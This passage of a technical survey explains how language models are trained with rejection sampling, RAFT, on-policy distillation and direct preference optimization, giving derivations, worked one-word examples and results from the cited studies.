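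The rejection rate is more direct evidence that the gradient helps. A program that draws eight solutions at random, one after another, and keeps each only if it beats the best so far should reject about 66% of them. Wang, Cai and colleagues measured rejection rates of 29% to 40% for the candidates suggested by their gradients. So the gradient points towards better tokens much more often than chance, even though it comes from a biased estimator.

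It is harder to judge how much compute the method needs. Wang, Cai and colleagues report up to 40.2% fewer model calls than the sampling methods, but they count a pass over a whole solution as one call, the same as generating a single token. For a solution of 1,000 tokens, such a pass requires roughly 1,000 times as much arithmetic. It can take about as long as generating one token on otherwise idle hardware, but not on a server already processing many requests together. Each new gradient also requires a backward pass through both the language model and the reward model. Wang, Cai and colleagues run fewer of these passes by reusing a gradient until one of the chosen tokens changes.

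They acknowledge that existing serving software would need careful redesign to run gradient descent during generation, and that the two models must share a vocabulary. On the base version of the same model, training against the reward with GRPO reached 70.8% on MATH-500, almost the same as the 71.0% from gradient-guided decoding. GRPO's extra computation happens before deployment, and the trained model then answers each question with a single ordinary response, whereas gradient-guided decoding needs the reward model, the extra solutions and the backward passes for every question.

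## Rejection sampling and distillation: treating sampled text as fixed data

Gumbel-Softmax keeps the reward's gradient by replacing the discrete token with a smooth approximation. Simpler methods do without that gradient. They sample text, store it and train on it with an ordinary supervised loss, as if someone else had written it. The probabilities in the loss depend on the model's parameters, and backpropagation differentiates through them as usual. The text also depends on the parameters, because the model wrote it, but a stop-gradient at the sampling step leaves that dependence out of the update. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) gives computational tractability as the reason for stopping gradients there.

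A model trained only to copy its own output would learn nothing useful, so these methods need a way to favour better text. Rejection sampling uses a filter to select which responses to keep. In on-policy distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) scores each token generated by the model being trained (the student).

### Keeping the best of several responses

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt, scores them and keeps the one with the highest reward. A developer can do this for every user question without training the model, but the model then has to generate n responses for each answer. Fine-tuning the model on the highest-reward responses moves this extra sampling into training.

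Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, describe reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) as a loop of three steps. The current model writes n responses to each prompt in a batch. The program keeps only those with the highest reward, which for mathematics usually means the correct ones. It then fine-tunes the model on this set $\mathcal{D}$ with the usual loss, and the loop starts again:

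$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The reward doesn't appear in this formula. It has already done its work by deciding what goes into $\mathcal{D}$.

The idea is older than RAFT. Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced expert iteration in 2017 for the board game Hex. In their method, a tree search finds better moves than the network would choose by itself, and the network learns to imitate them. STaR (2022) applied a similar loop to written reasoning. Xiong and colleagues note that STaR takes a single greedy response per problem and restarts from the original pretrained model in each round, while RAFT samples several responses and continues from the current model. For difficult problems, STaR also puts the correct answer in the prompt, so the model only has to write reasoning that leads to it.

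Meta used only rejection sampling for the early versions of its Llama 2 chat models (2023) and added PPO later. The 70-billion-parameter model generated all the samples, and the smaller models trained on its best responses.

### What selection costs, and how far it can move a model

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts is correct is $1 - (1-p)^n$. With a 5% success rate and 16 attempts, this is 56%. The other 44% of the time, generating 16 responses produces no training data.

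| Responses per prompt | Chance of a correct one at $p$ = 50% | At $p$ = 5% | At $p$ = 0.1% | KL bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94% | 19% | 0.4% | 0.64 |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 56% | 1.6% | 1.84 |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 96% | 6.2% | 3.17 |

The training data therefore lean towards problems that the model can already solve. The same happens when developers use sampling to choose prompts for reinforcement learning. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's developers sampled 16 responses to each multimodal question and discarded the question if all 16 were wrong. If the model answers certain questions correctly 5% of the time, this rule discards almost half of them, even though the model could have learned from them.

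The last column gives a limit on how far best-of-n can move the distribution of responses away from the original model. It comes from a short calculation. Let $u$ be the share of the model's responses that score below a given response. For an ordinary draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, so the selection makes a response at rank $u$ more likely by exactly that factor. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor over the selected responses, for which the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$:

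$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log n + (n-1)\log u\big] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The formula is exact if no two responses have the same score, and ties can only make the divergence smaller. In the one-word policy, for example, the best of four draws is "yes" 59% of the time instead of 20%, and the divergence is 0.36 nats, below the bound of 0.64.

Because the bound grows with the logarithm of n, increasing n moves the selected text away from the original model only slowly. The policy in Nel's GRADE experiment moved about 10 nats from its reference model, and one round of best-of-n would need some 60,000 responses per prompt for the bound to reach that figure. This offers some protection against reward hacking, since the original model had a fair chance of writing any text that is selected. But the bound covers only the selection in a single round.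 RAFT repeats the selection many times, each time starting from the model that the last round produced, and a model may also generalise from its training examples in ways the bound does not cover.

### Filtered fine-tuning is REINFORCE without the failures

Rejection sampling looks like supervised learning, yet it is very close to the policy gradient. Suppose that REINFORCE draws $N$ responses, gives a reward of 1 to the $k$ correct ones and 0 to the rest, and uses no baseline. The wrong responses drop out of the estimate:

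$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^{(n)} \mid x) = \frac{k}{N} \cdot \left[ \frac{1}{k} \sum_{\text{correct}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^{(n)} \mid x) \right]$$

The expression in brackets is the update from ordinary fine-tuning on the correct responses. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) likewise treats RAFT-type algorithms as a special case of REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1.

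Because of the factor $k/N$, REINFORCE gives less weight to prompts on which the model rarely succeeds. Keeping one correct response per prompt instead gives full weight to every prompt with at least one success. In the one-word policy, the average REINFORCE update is 0.16. Keeping one "yes" from each group of four draws that contains any gives an average update of $0.59 \times 0.8 = 0.47$.

The match is also exact only for the first gradient step on a batch, because later steps use responses from an older policy. RAFT does not correct for this. Xiong and colleagues built a variant, RAFT++, that does, using PPO's probability ratios and clipping.

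A larger difference than these weightings is whether the model learns from wrong responses. With a baseline, a wrong response gets a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely. Filtered fine-tuning lowers the probability of wrong responses only indirectly, because raising some probabilities must lower others. If a policy has only two possible words, penalising "no" is as good as rewarding "yes". But when a long mathematical solution is penalised for being wrong, the probability can move to many other wrong solutions, so it is not obvious in advance how much training on failures will help.

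### Why developers kept using it

STaR and two of its successors, ReST and ReST-EM, discard failed responses, which makes training more stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that the resulting objective has an upper bound, because the log-probability of a good response cannot exceed 0. The log-probability of a bad response has no lower limit, so training on a stored set of failures can keep lowering it long after the model has stopped writing anything similar, and can damage other behaviour.

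Rejection sampling is also easy to run. One program generates and filters the responses and saves them as text, and another fine-tunes the model on them later, perhaps on different hardware. The method needs no value network and, like REINFORCE, works with any scorer. Plain RAFT never uses the probabilities that the sampling engine assigned to the tokens, so small differences between those and the training engine's probabilities do not enter the loss.

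The filter can also combine checks that would be awkward to turn into one reward. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes such a filter, used to prepare Alibaba's Qwen3 for reinforcement learning. In the first stage of training the model to reason, the developers sampled several solutions per problem from an earlier model, QwQ-32B, and removed those with wrong final answers, heavy repetition, signs of guessing, or summaries that contradicted the reasoning. When QwQ-32B consistently failed a problem, human annotators assessed its responses. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, the developers used rejection sampling again, this time on Qwen3's own responses, to keep its reasoning ability from weakening when they fine-tuned it to answer without showing its reasoning.

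Training a model on its own text can make it worse, however. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 study by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes an experiment that trained Qwen3-32B on its own responses to a broad set of prompts, with no filter. The model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate, even though the average update is zero by the same identity that makes baselines unbiased. The likely explanation is that each finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so training on it changes the model a little, and from then on the stored text comes from an earlier version of the model. A filter has to improve the model enough to outweigh this loss.

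### Comparisons with GRPO

In the experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, RAFT beat PPO but lost to leave-one-out REINFORCE. Xiong and colleagues ran a broader comparison on mathematics with automatically checked answers. Each training iteration used 1,024 problems with four responses each. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks (Math500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench), with 16 attempts at each problem.

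| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE, rewards of 1 and −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

GRPO beat RAFT by 4.0 points on the Qwen model. RAFT++, which like RAFT does not train on failures, trailed GRPO by only 0.2 points on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama. So most of GRPO's lead over RAFT came from how it handles old samples rather than from training on failures.

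The failures mattered more as training went on. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed down, and GRPO overtook it. By then the entropy of the RAFT++ policy had collapsed. A method that reinforces only successful samples soon stops finding new solutions. With DAPO's higher upper clipping limit, RAFT++ kept more variety in its outputs on Llama and did better late in training.

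To find out which failures help training, Xiong and colleagues also removed prompts on which all four responses were wrong. This improved their REINFORCE baseline considerably, and they conclude that GRPO works mainly because it ignores such prompts. Their own results make this doubtful, because subtracting the group's mean reward also gives those prompts an advantage of zero, and the variant that did so did not achieve a higher reward.

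A smaller study by Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, found that training on failed samples can be essential. They trained three small models on 1,800 school mathematics problems and tested them on five English-language mathematics benchmarks. RAFT's average score was close to GRPO's for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (36.0 against 37.3) and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model (19.0 against 20.1). For a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO raised the average from 19.8 to 25.6, while RAFT lowered it to 8.7.

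Part of that collapse may come from details of the method. This version of RAFT kept the highest-scoring response to every prompt, and correct formatting earned a small bonus, so it could keep a well-formatted wrong answer. Carrino and colleagues ran a cleaner test by setting all negative advantages in GRPO to zero. This variant scored 17.0 with the smallest model, still below the starting point, but scored only 1.6 and 0.3 points below full GRPO with the other two. Negative feedback seems to matter most for a model that fails most of the time. The study covers only small models trained on a narrow set of problems, so it is weak evidence about large ones.

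### On-policy distillation

Rejection sampling either keeps or discards each response. A better model, if one is available, can provide far more information than that choice does.

Traditionally, the better model acts as a teacher, writing responses for the student to imitate. This is again supervised fine-tuning on fixed text, with the exposure bias that Ranzato and colleagues described. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response instead, and the teacher then computes the probability it would have given each token in the finished text.

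The usual objective is the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's next-token distributions, added up over the prefixes in the student's own responses. At one prefix $s_t$, which consists of the prompt and the tokens so far, let $p_v$ be the student's probability for token $v$ and $q_v$ the teacher's. The divergence is then

$$D_t(\theta) = \sum_v p_v \log \frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

This version, which averages over the student's tokens, goes by the name of reverse KL. If the prefix stays fixed, differentiating by the product rule gives two sums:

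$$\nabla_\theta D_t = \sum_v (\nabla_\theta p_v) \log \frac{p_v}{q_v} + \sum_v \nabla_\theta p_v$$

The second sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. The log-derivative rule behind REINFORCE turns the first into an average over tokens that the student samples:

$$\nabla_\theta D_t = -\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) \big], \qquad A_t = \log \frac{q_{y_t}}{p_{y_t}}$$

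This is a policy gradient in which each token has its own advantage. A token gets a positive grade if the teacher finds it more likely than the student does, and a negative one if the teacher finds it less likely. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation*, write out the loss that a program actually minimises:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(A_t) \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

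With the stop-gradient on the grade, no gradient passes through the teacher or through the draw.

If the one-word policy learns from a teacher that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, the advantage is $\log(0.9/0.2) = 1.50$ for "yes" and $\log(0.1/0.8) = -2.08$ for "no". Multiplying by the derivatives of the log-probabilities, 0.8 and −0.2, gives updates of 1.20 and 0.42. Both are positive, so the policy moves towards "yes" whichever word it samples. Estimating the gradient to within 10% takes about 30 samples, compared with 400 for REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline.

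Some implementations avoid this noise by computing $D_t$ exactly. This is feasible because the sum at a single position has only one term per token in the vocabulary, whereas computing the expected reward exactly would require summing over all possible responses. Other implementations use only the sampled token, or a short list of likely tokens, because comparing whole vocabularies at every position of a long response takes a lot of computation.

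### The term that the update leaves out

The derivation held the prefix fixed. But the student wrote the prefix, so a change in its parameters also changes which prefixes it will reach. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, derive the gradient of the complete objective. In it, each token answers for all the disagreement that follows:

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_t \Big( A_t + \sum_{t' > t} A_{t'} \Big) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

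On-policy distillation keeps $A_t$ and drops the inner sum.

For example, suppose that a student and its teacher both begin a response with "A" or "B", each with probability ½. Their distributions match after "A" but diverge by 1 nat after "B". The full gradient would make the student less likely to write "B", because of the divergence that follows. The shortened update changes only what the student writes after "B", since the two models already agree on the first word. If the student can learn to match the teacher after every prefix, the two updates lead to the same result in the end. If the student is too small for that, only the full gradient would steer it away from prefixes after which it matches the teacher poorly.

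In return, the update avoids the noise that accumulates when credit for a long response is spread across all its tokens. The program can also grade a response before the student finishes it. Thinking Machines Lab concedes that including future terms is more mathematically correct, but it found no gain from them in its experiments.

### A grade for every token

A right-or-wrong label carries at most one bit of information, however long the response is. At a 5% success rate, it carries 0.29 bits on average. A teacher model scores each position separately, so the amount of feedback grows with response length.

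The grades also help with credit assignment. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a small student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and ignored the melting. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed from the earlier text. Leave-one-out REINFORCE or GRPO would have given all of those tokens the same advantage.

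Grading a response is faster than writing it, because the teacher reads the whole response in one forward pass while the student generates it token by token. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), running three frozen models over each response instead of one raised the time per training step by only a fifth, from 868 to 1,043 seconds, because generation took up most of the step.

### Costs compared with reinforcement learning

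The developers of Qwen3 trained their large models in four stages, including two of reinforcement learning, and then distilled them into the small ones. Their report puts the cost of distillation at a tenth of the GPU hours of the four-stage process. Thinking Machines Lab reproduces the most direct comparison from that report, in which both methods started from a model that had already learned from teacher-written text:

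| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | GPQA-Diamond accuracy | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written text only | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines Lab then ran a similar experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base. Fine-tuning on 400,000 teacher-written examples brought the model to 60% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. The company reports a 9- to 30-fold saving relative to an estimate of how much more teacher-written text would have been needed to reach 70%, rather than relative to a reinforcement learning run of its own.

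Another of its experiments did include such a run. The company trained a model with reinforcement learning, then used it as a teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy caught up with the teacher in fewer than 10 steps, where reinforcement learning had taken 70, and the company estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) found a smaller advantage over GRPO. In 150 updates, a variant of on-policy distillation took a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 10% to above 41% on AIME 2024, while GRPO reached about 25%.

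All these figures leave out what it took to create the teacher. In the Thinking Machines Lab experiment, the teacher got its ability from the same reinforcement learning run that distillation appears to beat. Distillation copies good solutions that reinforcement learning has to search for. This makes it attractive to a developer with one strong model and several smaller ones to train, or with several specialised models to merge, as in DeepSeek-V4. Developers still need some other method to produce the strongest model.

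### When the teacher's grades stop helping

For reverse KL to work well, the student must already be able to write what the teacher prefers. Suppose the one-word student gives "yes" a probability of 0.001 and the teacher gives it 0.999. The gradient of the reverse KL is only about 0.014, because the student almost never writes "yes" and so almost never receives the teacher's high grade for it. The gradient of the forward KL is 0.998, because forward KL averages over the teacher's tokens.

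Zhang and colleagues traced a complete breakdown of training to this effect. Their student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, ended its responses with a different special token from its teacher's. Training suppressed the student's end token because the teacher gave it an extremely low probability, and the student could not learn the teacher's end token because it never sampled it. The student gradually lost the ability to stop, and its responses grew longer and more repetitive. Its predictions still overlapped strongly with the teacher's because the teacher, given a page of repetitive text, also assigned high probability to more repetition. Zhang and colleagues call this spurious agreement. Matching the two end tokens, or ignoring the grade at that position, solved the problem.

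They also propose a more general remedy, switching to forward KL wherever the student gives too little probability to the teacher's likely tokens. This raised average accuracy on mathematics by 1.4 to 2.5 points over standard on-policy distillation. Fine-tuning on teacher-written text before on-policy distillation helps for the same reason, and Qwen3-VL's developers trained their small models in that order.

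Long responses cause a related difficulty. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a 32-billion-parameter teacher finished solutions to competition problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter student had begun. The longer the student's part, the less often the teacher reached the right answer and the less confident its predictions became. In training, results improved as the maximum response length rose from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens, levelled off around 16,000 and declined at 39,000.

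Liu and colleagues argue that, once the teacher's predictions are nearly flat, training reinforces the student's existing tendencies. But the formula for $A_t$ suggests that training should make the student more random, because when the teacher assigns all tokens equal probability, the highest grades go to the tokens to which the student assigns the *lowest* probability. In either case, the grades no longer contain much information about the problem. Liu and colleagues therefore add a bonus for tokens after which the teacher's predictions are more confident, which added 2.6 points on average for a 7-billion-parameter student.

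Even a confident teacher's grades can mislead the student, because they reflect what the teacher would do next, not what the student can finish. Suppose the teacher gives higher grades to an elegant method that the student completes correctly one time in ten, while the student's own clumsy method works four times in ten. Moving towards the teacher then lowers the student's accuracy. Xu and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the teacher's grades at a given point are negatively correlated with the student's chances of success from there. To correct for this, they brought back part of the outcome reward that distillation had made unnecessary. They checked the final answer, then strengthened the grades that agreed with the outcome and weakened the others. This raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks by 3.5 points for a student with 1.7 billion parameters and 2.4 points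 for one with 4 billion.

Students also gain only part of their teacher's improvement. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers*, used GRPO to improve an 8-billion-parameter teacher by about 26 points on 120 competition problems. A 1.7-billion-parameter student then gained 13.4 points from this teacher, and a 0.6-billion-parameter student gained 7.9. For the smaller student, 23% of the training problems were solvable by the teacher but never solved by the student in eight attempts. On those problems, the student's responses rarely get close to a correct solution, so grading them is of limited use. Rejection sampling has the same limitation, but it is milder here because the teacher can still grade the failed attempts.

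Piskorz and colleagues tested whether the student needs to write the text at all by changing its source and keeping the rest of the training the same. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter ones on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. The best average accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text. The direction of the KL divergence mattered more than the source of the text. Accuracy was between 71% and 73% in every setting with forward KL, but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL, depending mostly on the learning rate.

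Student-written text did help on harder versions of the arithmetic task. But it requires new samples throughout training, while a developer can generate the teacher's text once and reuse it. With either kind of text, the student saw the teacher's full probabilities at every position, so for familiar tasks this detailed feedback may account for more of the benefit than on-policy sampling does.

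## Direct preference optimization: learning from comparisons without sampling

Rejection sampling and on-policy distillation require the model to keep generating new text during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains it only on existing pairs of responses to the same prompt, labelled to show which one people preferred. Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced DPO in 2023 and showed that minimising an ordinary classification loss on such pairs leads, in principle, to the same policy as maximising reward under a KL penalty.

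### From a reward to a ratio of policies

For one prompt, the KL-penalised objective is an average over the policy's responses:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Now define a distribution that takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

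The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through $\pi^*$:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

If we substitute this for the reward in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

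The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

Suppose the one-word policy has a reference probability of 0.2 for "yes", the reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 otherwise, and $\beta = 1$. The normalizing constant is then $0.2e + 0.8 = 1.344$, and the best policy writes "yes" about 40% of the time.

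Researchers knew this formula before DPO, but it was hard to use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got rid of the constant with the standard statistical model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model. It says that the probability of preferring response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

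A reward difference of 1, for example, means that people choose the better response 73% of the time. Developers already used this model to train reward models. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and disappears when we subtract one from the other. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, and maximising the probability of the choices people made, gives the DPO loss:

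$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \big[ \log \mathrm{sigmoid}( \beta h_w - \beta h_l ) \big], \qquad h = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $h$ is the log-ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. $h_w$ and $h_l$ are its values for the preferred and rejected responses, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of comparisons.

In the one-word example, people would choose "yes" over "no" 73% of the time. The loss is lowest when the two log-ratios differ by 1, which happens only when the policy writes "yes" 40% of the time.

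### Where the sampling went, and what replaced it

The RLHF objective averages over responses sampled from the policy, whose distribution changes with the parameters, while the DPO loss averages over a fixed dataset $\mathcal{D}$. As in pretraining, the program only computes the probabilities of tokens already in the dataset, so backpropagation can compute the gradient. DPO avoids having to differentiate through sampled tokens by replacing the RLHF objective with one that should have the same optimal policy.

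That holds only if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the network can represent $\pi^*$, and training reaches the minimum. The comparisons must also cover the responses that the policy might generate, which is hard to achieve with a finite dataset.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a policy that minimizes the DPO loss but that the original objective rules out. Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of ½ each and a third response zero, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. The DPO loss is as low as it can get whenever the policy gives the second response zero probability, so a policy that writes the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% is optimal. The original objective rules this policy out because the KL penalty would be infinite.

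A real language model never gives a response exactly zero probability, so this is an extreme case. But in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu, Fu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of a response missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO is partly protected against this because it applies the KL penalty to the responses the policy generates.

### One update

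The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\, \mathrm{sigmoid}(\hat r_l - \hat r_w) \big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big], \qquad \hat r = \beta h$$

Rafailov and colleagues call $\hat r$ the implicit reward, since the policy itself supplies it.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the preferred response, and 0.37 times as likely to write the rejected one. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3. The loss is $-\log \mathrm{sigmoid}(0.3) = 0.554$, and the gradient weight is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(-0.3) = 0.426$. The update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with each gradient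 scaled by $0.1 \times 0.426 = 0.043$.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5. Swapping the two log-ratios in the example would give a weight of 0.574, so pairs that the policy ranks wrongly get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weight can cause the model to produce degenerate text.

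The DPO update closely resembles leave-one-out REINFORCE with two samples, where the better response gets a positive advantage and the worse one gets an equal negative advantage. However, DPO takes both responses from a stored dataset instead of sampling them from the current policy.

The weight shrinks as the margin grows, but it never reaches zero. If the same response wins every time, DPO keeps widening the margin, whatever the value of $\beta$. A variant, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), addresses this overfitting with a squared error that pulls the gap between the log-ratios towards a fixed target. Another variant, KTO, learns from single responses marked as good or bad instead of pairs.

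### What the inventors wanted and what they found

Rafailov and colleagues mention the discreteness of text when they explain why earlier work had used reinforcement learning, but their stated reasons for DPO are practical. RLHF with PPO was complex and often unstable, and it required training several language models and sampling from the policy throughout. The sampling step had also made something like PPO necessary.

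In the paper's most controlled test, GPT-2-large continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier provided the true reward. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly.

For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. On news articles, which neither policy had seen in training, DPO won 36% of the time and PPO 26%. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose them 54% of the time when its prompt asked for concise summaries, but 47% when it did not.

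The dialogue experiment provides less evidence about PPO. Rafailov and colleagues had only a publicly available PPO model, and they could not get it to outperform Pythia-2.8B, the pretrained model they used to build their DPO policy. They therefore used the best of 128 samples as a stand-in for PPO. Their largest model had 6 billion parameters.

### The cost compared with PPO

DPO loads two models, the policy and the frozen reference, while PPO loads up to four. For models of 7 billion parameters, the memory figures given earlier add up to 126 GB for DPO and 252 GB for PPO with four models. Because DPO's training text never changes, Lambert recommends computing the reference model's log-probabilities once, storing them and unloading the model, which reduces the total to 112 GB.

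The larger saving is in time and engineering. PPO has to generate each response token by token before learning from it. DPO processes all the tokens of a stored response in parallel, so developers don't need an inference engine or a system for copying new weights to it, and there can be no mismatch between sampler and trainer. Developers still have to generate responses and collect preferences beforehand, but RLHF also needs this data to train its reward model.

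### What offline training gives up

A policy that trains on stored pairs gets no feedback on its current mistakes, so if it develops a recurring error that appears in none of the pairs, the loss does not correct it.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters by training policies with the IPO loss both offline and online. The offline policies learned from a fixed set of human comparisons. The online policies generated new pairs of responses throughout training, and a preference model chose the winners. The preference model had learned from the same human comparisons, so the online policies had no additional human information. A separate model judged the results.

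On all four datasets, which covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, the online policies generally won more often at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak win rate. The gap was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues had tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, so tuning does not explain the result. The diversity of the offline data, the quality of its responses and the size of the policy do not explain it either. The offline method did better when its data resembled the starting policy's own outputs. The comparison did not match the two methods for compute, and the online policies used more.

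They also noticed that the offline policies were better at telling which of two responses people preferred, yet wrote worse responses. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained a 1-billion-parameter model with the DPO loss to prefer lists of vertices that form a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route that visits every vertex of a graph once. On new graphs, its implicit reward was higher for the correct list 99.3% of the time, but the model never produced a correct list when it had to write one itself.

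The loss allows this. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 0.3 requires the log-ratios to differ by only 3, and multiplying the probability of a correct response by $e^3 \approx 20$ is enough to do that. If that probability started at one in a billion, the model will still almost never write the correct response.

#### Falling probabilities

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 would give the same loss as the +2 and −1 in the worked example, but the preferred response would then be less likely than it was before training. Lambert describes this as a core issue with DPO, since the probabilities of both responses often fall, with the rejected one falling further. The lost probability has to go to other text, which the preference data don't cover.

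A DPO update can make the preferred response less likely, because responses share parameters in a real network. An update for one pair also changes the logits of responses outside the pair, and one of those logits can rise more than the preferred response's. If every response had its own independent logit, a small update would always make the preferred response more likely.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the effect likelihood displacement and shows that it can move probability to responses with the opposite meaning. In its experiments, using DPO to train a model to refuse unsafe prompts could make it less likely to refuse. The problem arises when the model's internal representations of the preferred and rejected responses are too similar. Removing the most similar pairs from the data prevented it.

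The probabilities of preferred responses did not fall substantially when Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with DPO and regularly generated new pairs. Adding a loss term designed to hold those probabilities up brought no benefit.

#### Length

DPO adds up log-probabilities over the tokens of a response. At $\beta = 0.1$, raising every token's log-probability by 0.01 adds 0.1 to the implicit reward of a 100-token response and 1.0 to that of a 1,000-token response. When people prefer the longer of two responses, a tiny change per token can therefore reduce the loss substantially. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) addresses this by averaging the log-probabilities instead of adding them.

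Length bias can also arise outside offline training. In chat experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, it was the policies generating new responses whose outputs grew steadily longer, because the reward model scored longer responses higher. In their mathematics experiments, responses sometimes became very short when the reference model stayed fixed, and accuracy fell too.

#### A reward that depends on wording

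DPO does without a separate reward model, but its implicit reward is not always a good substitute. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback, a set of AI-labelled preferences, starting from six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each pair shared the same data, loss and starting model, but the explicit model computed its score from the network's internal representation of the response, while the implicit one used token probabilities.

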